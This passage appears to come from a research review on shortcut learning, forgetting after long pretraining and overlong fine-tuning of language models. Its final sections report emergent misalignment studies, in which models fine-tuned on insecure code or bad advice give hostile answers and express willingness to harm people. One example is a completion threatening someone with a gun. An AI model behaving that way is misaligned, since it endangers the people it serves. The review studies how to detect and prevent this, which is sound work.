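In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found a similar benefit from longer training. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, for 20 epochs on the sentence-implication dataset MultiNLI, where the shortcut was to answer yes if the second sentence reused the first one's words. They also trained BERT to recognise paraphrased questions, where the shortcut was to call any two questions with the same words paraphrases.

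In-distribution accuracy levelled off after about three epochs on both tasks, but accuracy on tests designed to defeat the shortcuts kept rising until around the tenth. On the sentence task, BERT scored 62.5 per cent on the harder test after the longer run, compared with 53.8 per cent in earlier work that used fewer epochs. In-distribution accuracy was almost the same, at 84.5 and 84.0 per cent. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on the harder test, so BERT still relied heavily on the shortcut.

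The improvement came from a small number of counterexamples. Among MultiNLI's 393,000 training examples, 727 had complete word overlap but a negative answer. When the researchers removed the 6.4 per cent of examples that most strongly contradicted the shortcut, most of the pretrained models they tested fell to near chance on the harder test. Removing the same number at random did not cause this drop. The loss on the minority examples fell more slowly than the average loss and took more than 15 epochs to approach zero.

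Longer training helped much less with paraphrases, where accuracy on the harder test rose only from 33.5 to 36.1 per cent. The paraphrase training set had only 247 counterexamples, and the task itself was harder. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each harder test, the models quickly reached 100 per cent on the sentence task but struggled to reach 90 per cent on paraphrases.

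### Conditions that decide the direction

Tu and colleagues' removal experiment shows directly that recovery can depend on counterexamples. Consistent with this, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the shortcut dominates when almost no examples contradict it.

The number of counterexamples to the shortcut matters, but not in a simple way. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, networks with unlimited fresh data eventually learned the core rule perfectly, even when the shortcut was right 99 per cent of the time. With a fixed set of 40,000 examples, the networks were much less accurate when the shortcut was strong. In Chou and Hoang's experiments with two-layer networks, fewer counterexamples improved the odds of overcoming the shortcut.

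The experimental evidence on network depth is mixed. Two layers did better than one when the task was to say whether a sum was odd or even. But when the task was to find the sum's remainder after division by 3 and the shortcut was the largest number's remainder, the best single-layer network succeeded in 15 of 30 runs and the best two-layer network in 8. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for the reversal.

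Experiments on noise in training link small batches and large step sizes to less reliance on shortcuts, and noisy inputs to more reliance. The explanations for these effects are still inferred.

Regularisation can undo a recovery from the shortcut. When Chou and Hoang made weight decay four times as strong, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks still found the core rule with a 90 per cent shortcut, but 15 of them later returned to near-shortcut performance. Penalising large weights discourages memorising, but it may also make the core feature harder to maintain if that feature needs larger weights than the shortcut does.

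**The difficulty of memorising.** This condition is mostly inferred. It would explain why worst-group gains under standard training are limited when a network can fit every exception, and why Qiu and colleagues' networks did better with fresh examples. But fresh data also contain many more distinct counterexamples, so an experiment to separate the two effects would have to make memorising harder while keeping the counterexamples the same.

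## Why language models pretrained for longer can be harder to fine-tune

In the experiments described so far, the extra training was on the task that contained the shortcut. Language models get most of their training earlier, in pretraining, and the length of pretraining also affects the results of fine-tuning. A model pretrained for longer is usually better before fine-tuning, but it can lose more of its abilities during fine-tuning. The evidence for this concerns fragility and forgetting. There is much less evidence on whether such a model also learns more shortcuts during fine-tuning.

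### The OLMo-1B checkpoints

Springer and colleagues were able to fine-tune OLMo-1B from different stages of its pretraining because its developers had published checkpoints from throughout the process. One of the fine-tuning datasets was Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations used to train language models to act as assistants. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best results on the fine-tuning task.

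After this fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

The decline began at around 2.5 trillion tokens, but not on every measure. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its score on that task, while its scores on some text benchmarks fell. They found no decline in the larger OLMo-7B, which they tested with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model may not have reached the point where the decline begins.

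*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) provides independent support. It measures stability, meaning whether a model still reaches the same solution after a small disturbance during fine-tuning. Longer pretraining reduced stability in BERT models and in OLMo models fine-tuned on maths problems, but increased it in small image networks.

### Growing sensitivity in controlled experiments

The OLMo-1B checkpoints come from a single run whose learning rate fell over time, so the later checkpoints had lower learning rates as well as more training text. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

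The researchers first added random noise to the weights of pretrained models. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer, an effect they call *progressive sensitivity*. At first, the benefit of more pretraining outweighed the extra damage, so the noisy models improved. Later the damage grew faster than the benefit, and they got worse. With more noise, this turning point came earlier. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

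In practice, developers adjust the learning rate, and smaller steps can compensate for greater sensitivity. Springer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on six tasks with the best learning rate for each model. Very long pretraining eventually worsened the loss on the new task in two cases and the loss on ordinary web text in four. Only one task, a set of questions about social situations, showed neither effect. Nothing gets worse if the best learning rate falls fast enough as pretraining gets longer. If it falls more slowly, the model can still improve on the new task while losing some of its older abilities.

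Their theory explains why late pretraining might reduce a model's robustness more than it improves its skill. It models a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, from largest to smallest. Learning a feature of size σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ², but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise. With each feature learned, noise of size γ adds another 2*d*γ²σ to the expected loss, where *d* is the number of inputs.

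With 100 inputs and γ = 0.1, the added damage from a feature of size σ is 2σ. A feature of size 5 lowers the loss by 25 and adds 10, a net reduction of 15. A feature of size 1 lowers it by 1 and adds 2, a net increase of 1. The network learns the small features last, so beyond some point every further feature raises the noisy network's loss.

In this model, fine-tuning changes the size of each feature the network has learned but leaves unlearned features at zero. If a feature has size 1 in pretraining and the new task needs size 3, learning it first lowers the pretraining loss by 1, and fine-tuning then raises that loss by (3 − 1)² = 4. Penalising movement away from the pretrained network delays the harm but also makes the network worse at the new task.

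### Curvature and the size of the update

The damage depends on the *curvature* of the pretraining loss, which is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their pretrained values. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a standard approximation:

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ

Here Δ is the list of changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights, and H is a matrix that describes the curvature in every direction. The full approximation also has a term for the slope of the loss, but long pretraining makes the slope small. If only one weight changes, the formula becomes half the curvature times the square of the change.

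Suppose that longer pretraining lowers a model's loss from 3.00 to 2.95 but raises the curvature from 10 to 40. A change of 0.1 then adds 0.05 to the loss of the first model and 0.20 to the loss of the second:

| | Shorter pretraining | Longer pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 10 | 40 |
| Loss before fine-tuning | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| Loss after a change of 0.1 | 3.05 | 3.15 |
| Loss after a change of 0.05 | 3.01 | 3.00 |

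Only the larger change reverses the order of the two models, which is why the harm can depend so strongly on the learning rate.

Watts and colleagues checked the formula on models of 60 million parameters. It usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning, and was least accurate for high fine-tuning learning rates and long pretraining. It therefore works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction. They also measured the curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning had moved the weights, and it rose with the amount of pretraining.

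### Learning-rate decay or limited capacity

Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that this decay, rather than the amount of text alone, makes a model fragile. Their argument concerns *sharpness*, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most.

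The learning rate limits the sharpness, or curvature, of the regions where gradient descent can stay. Near a minimum with curvature *h*, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η*h*, where η is the learning rate. If η*h* is greater than 2, each step overshoots and lands further away than it started. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η. This limit is 2,000 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 20,000 at 0.0001. Networks tend to become sharper during training until they reach the limit, so lowering the learning rate allows sharpness to rise again. Language models are trained with more complicated optimisers, and nobody has proved that these follow the same rule.

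Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on published checkpoints, estimating sharpness by how much a little random noise changed a model's predictions. For two of the models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), the learning rate was constant for most of pretraining and decayed at the end. Their sharpness stayed flat until the decay began, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

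This timing is suggestive, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not prove causation. Watts and colleagues provide stronger evidence from small models, because they varied the length of the decay themselves. When the amount of text was fixed, shorter decays led to less forgetting at the same level of performance on the new task. The shortest decay they tried, 5 per cent of training, was best on this measure, although a decay of 20 per cent gave the best model before fine-tuning.

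The amount of text still seems to matter. Every model in Springer and colleagues' controlled experiments completed its learning-rate decay, yet those with more pretraining were more sensitive. One way to reconcile the results is that a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, which gives sharpness more time to rise. The experiments do not separate the effect of more text from the effect of more steps at low learning rates.

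Limited capacity is a competing explanation, but it cannot account for the effect of learning rate on forgetting. A model has a fixed number of weights, so the more closely it fits its pretraining text, the more it may have to forget to fit anything new. If so, forgetting would be unavoidable once a small model reached its capacity. Rofin and colleagues found that the same 1-billion-parameter model forgot less when they fine-tuned it at a lower learning rate to the same training loss.

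One proposed explanation is that doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the change in the model's internal representations, but less than doubles the reduction in loss. Reaching a given loss in large steps therefore changes the model more than reaching it in small ones. Starting from a sharper checkpoint had the same effect as raising the learning rate.

Capacity could still contribute, because storing more in the same number of weights might make a model sharper. The absence of harm in OLMo-7B fits both explanations.

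### Flatter pretraining, gradual changes and replay

If sharpness causes the damage, pretraining that avoids sharp regions should reduce it. Watts and colleagues tested *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours regions where the loss stays low after small changes to the weights, but roughly doubles the computation.

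They pretrained models of 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on computer code. When the models performed equally well on code, pretraining loss had risen by 0.1 with SAM and by 0.5 with the usual optimiser. SAM's advantage grew with the length of pretraining. It also remained when the researchers compared models with equal pretraining loss, so SAM was not simply slowing training.

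Using SAM only during the learning-rate decay kept much of the benefit and added about 10 per cent to the training compute. The researchers took OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the usual optimiser. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2). But its score fell 31 per cent less after fine-tuning on one set of maths problems, 22 per cent less on another and 35 per cent less on general instructions. It also fell 40 per cent less when the researchers rounded the model's weights to 4 bits to save memory. SAM did not reduce forgetting when the model was fine-tuned on a dataset about music.

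Other remedies change only fine-tuning. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the harm comes from switching abruptly to the new data. *Loss smoothing* starts fine-tuning on the pretraining loss and steadily shifts the weight to the new loss, over the first 16, 64 or 128 steps in their experiments. They compared it with *replay*, which mixes in pretraining text throughout fine-tuning and gives the old and new losses equal weight.

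They compared these methods with ordinary fine-tuning in 630 runs, starting from seven OLMo-1B checkpoints between 1.38 and 3.09 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning gave worse results from later checkpoints, as Springer and colleagues had found. With loss smoothing, performance held steady or improved across checkpoints, and the best result on one of the two instruction sets came from the last checkpoint. Replay also reduced the decline. Longer pretraining therefore does not always make a model a worse starting point for fine-tuning, even at this size.

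Patil and colleagues took an image model trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet and retrained it on other kinds of picture, such as sketches and paintings. After an abrupt switch, it classified only 14.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. Smoothing the switch over the first tenth of training raised this to 68.3 per cent, while replaying old data for the same period raised it to 68.2 per cent. Most of the protection therefore came from seeing the old data again. The gradual change mainly helped on the new pictures, and only by 0.2 percentage points.

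Replay can also improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replay helped small models as much as having 1.09 to 1.87 times the fine-tuning data, depending on the subject. When they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, replaying general data raised accuracy by up to 4.5 per cent on web navigation and 2 per cent on questions in Basque. Replay stopped helping the small models when most of the target data had already appeared in pretraining. Kotha and Liang also recommend fine-tuning from a checkpoint saved before the learning-rate decay. This fits the sharpness explanation, although they measured performance on the new task and not forgetting.

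The simplest precaution is to fine-tune at a lower learning rate. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that severe forgetting begins above a threshold rate, and that most of the forgetting appears on tests where the model has to write an answer, such as code or a maths solution. Most of the evidence on catastrophic overtraining comes from multiple-choice benchmarks, so it may understate the damage.

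### Whether longer pretraining leads to more shortcuts

None of these results shows that a model has started to use a shortcut. The studies often call their benchmarks out-of-distribution, but only because the questions differ from the fine-tuning data. A lower score on science questions shows that the model has lost ability, not that it has learned a misleading cue from the conversations.

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), Li, Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on Anthropic-HH. Checkpoints pretrained for longer had lower loss on new Anthropic-HH examples but higher loss on AlpacaFarm, a different set of instructions.

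They then fine-tuned a second copy of each checkpoint on AlpacaFarm and had a judge model compare the two copies' answers. The Anthropic-HH copy's win rate fell from 14 per cent to 9 per cent with longer pretraining. The researchers conclude that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. This could include greater sensitivity to shortcuts in the data, but each copy could equally have learned its dataset's legitimate style more thoroughly, and the win rate cannot distinguish the two. The researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational.

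The most direct test of how pretraining affects shortcut learning is older, and it suggests that more pretraining reduces reliance on surface features. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the published model, which had trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model to classify sentences by a grammatical feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". In the fine-tuning data, a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contained "the", gave the same answer. They then tested each model on sentences where the two features gave different answers, to see which one it had adopted.

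Only the published model often chose the grammatical feature without help, and even it frequently chose the surface one. The researchers then replaced a small share of the training data with counterexamples to the surface feature. The more pretraining a model had, the fewer it needed before it began to favour grammar:

| Pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the preference changed |
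|---|---|
| 1 million words | Change still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Mixed preference with none |

Most of the models with little pretraining could already recognise the grammatical features when no surface feature competed with them. Pretraining on more text mainly taught them to prefer the grammatical features over the surface ones.

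Two other comparisons gave similar results. Tu and colleagues found that RoBERTa, which had more pretraining data than BERT, did better on tests designed to defeat shortcuts. Lim and colleagues trained an image network to tell cats from dogs when colour was a shortcut. The network relied on colour when it started from random weights, but it relied more on the animal when it had first been trained on ImageNet. However, ImageNet contains cats and dogs, so the pretrained network had already learned features that distinguish them.

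These results cover much shorter pretraining, so they do not contradict catastrophic overtraining. Even RoBERTa's 30 billion words are about a hundredth of the text that OLMo-1B had processed when its fine-tuned performance declined. More pretraining could first make a model less likely to adopt shortcuts and later make it more fragile. None of these studies tested whether shortcut reliance also rises at that later stage. Doing so would require fine-tuning early and late OLMo-1B checkpoints on the same data with a known shortcut, then comparing them on a conflict test.

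## Supervised fine-tuning continued after the task is learned

Fine-tuning can also go on too long, regardless of how long pretraining lasted. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a language model learns to reproduce example answers. It usually learns their format first, then the task, and then details specific to that dataset. An in-distribution test shares those details, so the model's score on it can keep rising while its answers get worse under slightly different conditions.

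### An early peak in card arithmetic

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) tracked these stages in two open models, Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. The title abbreviates reinforcement learning (RL), out-of-distribution (OOD) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each question gave four playing cards, and the model had to write a formula that equalled 24 and used each card's number once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test.

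With the cards 1, 3, K and 6, the training rule counts K as 10, so one correct answer is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24. The new rule counts K as 13, so that answer is no longer valid, but (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 = 24 is. A model that has learned the arithmetic should solve both versions, while one that always treats K as 10 should fail the second.

Llama learned the format almost at once. At checkpoint 10, about 80 per cent of its attempts on the new-rule test had an invalid format. This fell to 1 per cent by checkpoint 30 and to less than 0.1 per cent by checkpoint 50. Accuracy on the same test peaked at 17.5 per cent at checkpoint 140.

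An earlier study with the same lead author, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* by Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), reports the same peak for Llama, followed by a fall to 9.0 per cent by the end of training at checkpoint 1,100. Qwen fell from 19.7 to 17.1 per cent. Accuracy under the training rule kept rising in both models.

The percentages come from a test of 234 questions. Llama went from 41 correct answers to 21, a substantial loss, but Qwen's drop from 46 to 40 could easily be chance. Llama's peak at checkpoint 140 also doesn't stand out much, because its accuracy had plateaued by about checkpoint 60 and fluctuated between 13 and 18 per cent from then until checkpoint 150.

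Another of the runs in Jin and colleagues' later study shows the decline more clearly:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy, training rule | Accuracy, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8% | 16.2% |
| 300 | 37.2% | 16.2% |
| 500 | 45.7% | 10.7% |
| 700 | 58.1% | 10.3% |
| 900 | 70.1% | 5.1% |
| 1,200 | 76.1% | 4.7% |

The decline began while the model was still getting most of the ordinary questions wrong, so training that continued after the task was learned does not fully explain it. Stopping at checkpoint 300 would have preserved the model's accuracy under the new rule, but its accuracy under the old rule would have been half of what it eventually reached.

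Jin and colleagues attribute the decline in accuracy to over-specialisation in the training rule. If they are right, "K means 10" is a shortcut by the definition used so far, and the model resembles the small transformers that came to prefer memorised labels to the ones in their prompts. But accuracy could also fall if the model read K correctly as 13 and then failed at the arithmetic. Counting the wrong answers that would have been right with K as 10 would distinguish these explanations, but neither study reports that count.

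The later study found the same pattern on two other tasks. In one, the models learned to give directions as compass points ("turn west") and were tested on relative directions ("turn left"). In the other, they learned to find the rank of a matrix and were tested on finding its determinant. The determinant is a different quantity, so a lower score on that test may mean only that the models had forgotten some mathematics.

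Forgetting is also the more likely explanation for the result of a larger experiment, which fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 on a public set of worked reasoning problems. The model's average score on six other benchmarks fell from 55.3 per cent before fine-tuning to 51.1 per cent afterwards, so later training was not undoing an early gain.

### Why loss and accuracy disagree

The training loss and the loss on new questions of the same kind both kept falling, so neither revealed the decline. The loss on new-rule questions began to rise after checkpoint 50, while accuracy on those questions was still improving. Stopping training when this loss was lowest would have been too early.

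The two measures can diverge because loss depends on how confident a model is, whereas accuracy depends only on which answer it gives. Suppose a model answers ten questions, and on each one it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 and a wrong answer 0.4. It always chooses the most likely answer, so it gets every question wrong. Its average loss is 1.20. After more training, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on two questions and 0.01 on the other eight. Accuracy has risen from zero to 20 per cent, but the average loss has more than tripled, to 3.79.

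Jin and colleagues propose that something similar happened in the card game. They suggest that as training continued, the model misread the face cards more often, which sharply raised the loss on those questions, but became more likely to find a working formula when it read the cards correctly. The improvement in finding formulas is plausible, but their error counts do not support the claim that misreading increased. The share of attempts that used the wrong numbers was 4.3 per cent at checkpoint 50 and 3.8 per cent at checkpoint 140.

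Another weakness of the loss is that it compares the model's output with a single reference answer, even though many formulas can be correct on tasks like this one. A model that gets better at finding a different correct formula can therefore have a higher loss.

The model with the lowest validation loss is not always the best one. In 2022, OpenAI reported that the validation loss of InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, began to rise after one epoch of supervised fine-tuning, yet people preferred the answers of models that had trained for longer. They were judging answers to ordinary requests, so the result does not show that the longer training was harmless under changed conditions.

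### What later reinforcement learning restores

In both card-game studies, the researchers followed supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Llama's accuracy under the new rule rose from 9.0 to 15.4 per cent (from 21 correct answers to 36), recovering three-quarters of the loss since its peak. Qwen returned to its peak of 46 correct answers. Both models lost some accuracy under the training rule.

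Jin and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helps because it rewards any formula that works. Supervised fine-tuning rewards only the formula in the training example and makes every alternative less likely, including the correct ones.

For Llama, the method worked only when it started from a checkpoint between about 420 and 1,200, where accuracy under the training rule was roughly 40 to 80 per cent. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely when it receives more reward than the model's answers usually do. If nearly all the answers are wrong, or nearly all are right, their rewards differ too little for the model to learn much.

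Outside that range, reinforcement learning could make things worse. In a series of Qwen runs with a different algorithm, reinforcement learning from checkpoint 800 raised new-rule accuracy from 14.1 to 19.7 per cent, but from checkpoint 1,300 it cut accuracy from 17.9 to 8.5 per cent. It rarely beat the best earlier checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning alone, so the researchers describe it as restoring an ability rather than creating one.

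Both studies also examined how fine-tuning changed the models' weights. A weight matrix can be broken down into a set of directions (singular vectors) and a strength for each one (singular values). Fine-tuning barely altered the strengths, so restoring the old ones made little difference, but restoring the old directions changed accuracy on both tests.

In the earlier study, Jin and colleagues took a Llama model trained with reinforcement learning and restored the directions it had before that stage. Its new-rule accuracy fell from 16.2 to 10.6 per cent. The same change to Qwen lowered accuracy only from 19.8 to 19.0 per cent. These interventions show where Llama stores the change but not which feature of the questions it had come to rely on.

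### A shortcut in the position of the answers

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested shortcut reliance by planting a shortcut in the fine-tuning data. They studied *continuous chain-of-thought*, in which a model reasons by feeding its internal states back into itself instead of writing out each step. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for six epochs on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

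The options in the training questions were arranged so that the correct answer was C about 75 per cent of the time. In the test questions, the correct answers were balanced across the four options. When the model got a test question wrong, it chose C about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for a model trained on the original answers. Evenly spread mistakes would have fallen on C 25 per cent of the time.

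Overall accuracy was only slightly lower than with the original data, so on its own it would have given little sign of the shortcut. The distribution of mistakes is more informative because every wrong C is a case where the model chose the option favoured in training instead of the correct answer.

A second experiment comes closer to showing reliance on a shortcut grow during training. The researchers used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Before each training question, they added a passage that hinted at the correct answer without stating it. They then tested the model with passages that hinted at a wrong answer. After one epoch, about 20 per cent of the model's wrong answers matched the hint. From the second epoch onwards, nearly all of them did. For a model trained without the added passages, the figure stayed below 10 per cent.

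The model trained with the passages scored almost 100 per cent when the passage hinted at the right answer, 13 per cent when there was no passage and close to zero when the passage hinted at a wrong answer. The model trained without them scored just over 60 per cent in every condition. Training with the hints had therefore biased the model towards the hinted answer and also left it much worse at answering without help.

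However, the sharp rise after the first epoch could be due to the extra training, a change in the training method, or both. During the first epoch, the model wrote out its reasoning in words. In each later epoch, the training procedure replaced another written step with an internal state. Zhang and colleagues could not separate the two effects because they did not train a second model on the same hints for the same number of epochs with written reasoning throughout.

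### Emergent misalignment after training on insecure code

Longer fine-tuning may also affect a model's behaviour well outside its task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, and some of the answers expressed a willingness to harm people. This was the original example of *emergent misalignment*.

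In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters. They trained two copies of each open model on insecure code and two on secure code, using different random seeds. Each copy made one pass through 5,400 examples, in about 40 steps. The secure-code models served as a control, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

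In the misalignment test, each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times. One opening described a betrayal by a trusted person and left the speaker's response blank. One model wrote that the speaker ended the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, and that the speaker threatened the person with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code. Another language model rated every completion from 0 to 10. A run counted as misaligned if the insecure-code model scored significantly lower than its secure-code counterpart.

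Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned with both seeds. Three others were misaligned with one, which makes seven affected runs out of 24. The researchers saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one at which the difference from the secure-code model was not yet significant. The table gives that step for each affected run, with the share of the coding task learned by then in brackets:

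| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Step 8 (93.3%) | Step 8 (100%) |
| Qwen3-235B | Step 24 (96.6%) | Step 12 (75.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Not affected | Step 28 (87.2%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Not affected | Step 32 (100%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Not affected | Step 36 (98.5%) |

In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have avoided a detectable effect while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the difference stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew quickly, after the model had already learned most of the coding task. The order of events is clearer than the exact timing, which is uncertain because the paper describes checkpoints every 5 steps but lists step numbers that do not match.

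In this experiment, "overtraining" has the unusual meaning of continuing to train on new examples after a model has mostly learned the task. No model trained on the same example twice. By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had processed about 1,000 examples and had little left to learn about writing insecure code from the remaining 4,400, but training on them continued to change its weights.

### Early stopping and lower learning rates

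Early stopping is harder to apply than the table suggests, because a developer needs a test for misalignment to find the right checkpoint. The two Qwen3-235B runs differed only in their random seed, yet the last safe step was 24 in one and 12 in the other. Progress on the coding task would not have revealed the difference. A checkpoint that shows no statistically significant effect may also still be affected, because a small change could go undetected.

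Schreiber and Goldstein tested the early-stopped models with adversarial prompts, which are worded to provoke misaligned behaviour. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as the model trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained insecure-code model. Qwen3-235B had apparently developed a tendency towards misalignment before ordinary prompts revealed it.

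Early stopping worked better overall for truthfulness, but it failed completely in two runs. Thirteen insecure-code runs did significantly worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In 11 of them, early stopping avoided the loss while keeping an average of 99 per cent of the task. In the other two, truthfulness had already dropped when one model had learned 5.9 per cent of the task and before the other had learned any of it.

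OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide the checkpoints needed for early stopping, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3 per cent of its default value. The gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56 on the ten-point scale, and the model kept 97.7 per cent of its performance on the coding task. They tried only one reduced rate, so a better setting may exist. A lower rate also reduces the total change to the weights, so the smaller gap could have come from either the smaller updates or the smaller total change.

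### Whether overtraining is the cause

Excessive training cannot be the whole cause of the emergent misalignment described in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, despite the paper's title. The control models were trained on secure code for the same number of steps, but the extra misalignment appeared only in models trained on insecure code, so the content of the data was necessary.

The claim fits medical advice less well. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned. On average, the misalignment appeared when a model had learned only 38.6 per cent of the task, and stopping early enough to prevent it always meant keeping less than 90 per cent of the task learning. The researchers point out that reckless medical advice is much closer than insecure code to test questions about safety and harm. Some of the measured misalignment may therefore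 be the behaviour the models were trained to show. Even so, a model that becomes misaligned before it has learned half its task is not overtrained.

In the medical experiment, early stopping avoided the spread to untruthfulness in four of six cases while keeping at least 90 per cent of task performance.

The small number of affected runs is another reason for caution. The figure of five in seven comes from only five models, two of which account for four of the runs. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects from insecure code only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, but other kinds of data can affect much smaller models. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on bad financial advice. After one epoch, about 40 per cent of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned.

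Ustaomeroglu and Qu mainly aimed to prevent this. They first identified 20 features of the model's internal activity that made the original model misbehave when changed in one direction and improved a misaligned model when changed in the other. They then added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss whenever training pushed one of these features in the harmful direction. One setting of the penalty cut misalignment after one epoch by an average of 93 per cent across six kinds of bad advice and insecure code, and the models still learned the narrow task almost as well as without the penalty.

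With more epochs, misalignment gradually returned. In one setting, it reached about 32 per cent after two epochs even though the penalty was still active. The penalty term stayed close to zero, so the 20 blocked features had not become active again. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one did not stop misalignment from returning. But the misalignment disappeared when the researchers replaced that layer's internal state with the original model's for every new word. The model had probably learned to use other features, in the same layer or earlier ones, that had the same effect.

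This supports part of the overtraining claim, since more training on the same examples produced more misalignment. It also shows that a single safeguard may not remove the effect, because as long as the examples reward harmful answers, training can strengthen another internal mechanism that produces them.

Other results suggest that the effect can level off quickly. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on a misaligned "teacher" model's answers to harmless questions, after removing any answers that were visibly misaligned. They measured misalignment after each epoch. In the Llama models, the average misalignment rate was 31.9 per cent after one epoch, 33.0 per cent after two and 33.5 per cent after three.

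The rate rose for longer when the student models wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored each word, going from 34.8 to 40.8 and then 42.2 per cent. The pace therefore depends on the training method as well as the length of training. These students never trained directly on bad examples, and measurements taken once per epoch cannot reveal a delay within the first epoch. The results are consistent with Schreiber and Goldstein's timing, but they give no reason to expect misalignment to keep growing with every additional epoch.

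Askin and colleagues also fine-tuned misaligned models further on good answers. A single epoch brought misalignment close to zero in most cases, even when the good answers concerned a different subject and a different kind of request. If the amount of fine-tuning were the main problem, this further training should have made the models worse. The evidence as a whole suggests that the examples determine whether misalignment rises or falls, while the number of steps and the learning rate affect how much it changes. Early stopping does not make harmful training data safe, but it is a useful precaution when the model learns the task well before the harm appears, as with insecure code.

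### Over-broad generalisation and the chat template

Emergent misalignment resembles shortcut learning in that more than one rule fits the training data. In the insecure-code data, both "write insecure code" and "act harmfully" fit every example, just as both shape and position fitted every picture of a star or a moon. The model may learn the broader rule, "act harmfully".

A model that uses a shortcut responds to a cue in its input. In emergent misalignment, the model gives harmful answers to questions that contain no code and no obvious cue from the training set. The trained behaviour is also harmful in itself, so the model is not using a flawed method to reach a good answer. "Over-broad generalisation" is therefore a more accurate description than "shortcut learning" unless an experiment identifies a particular cue.

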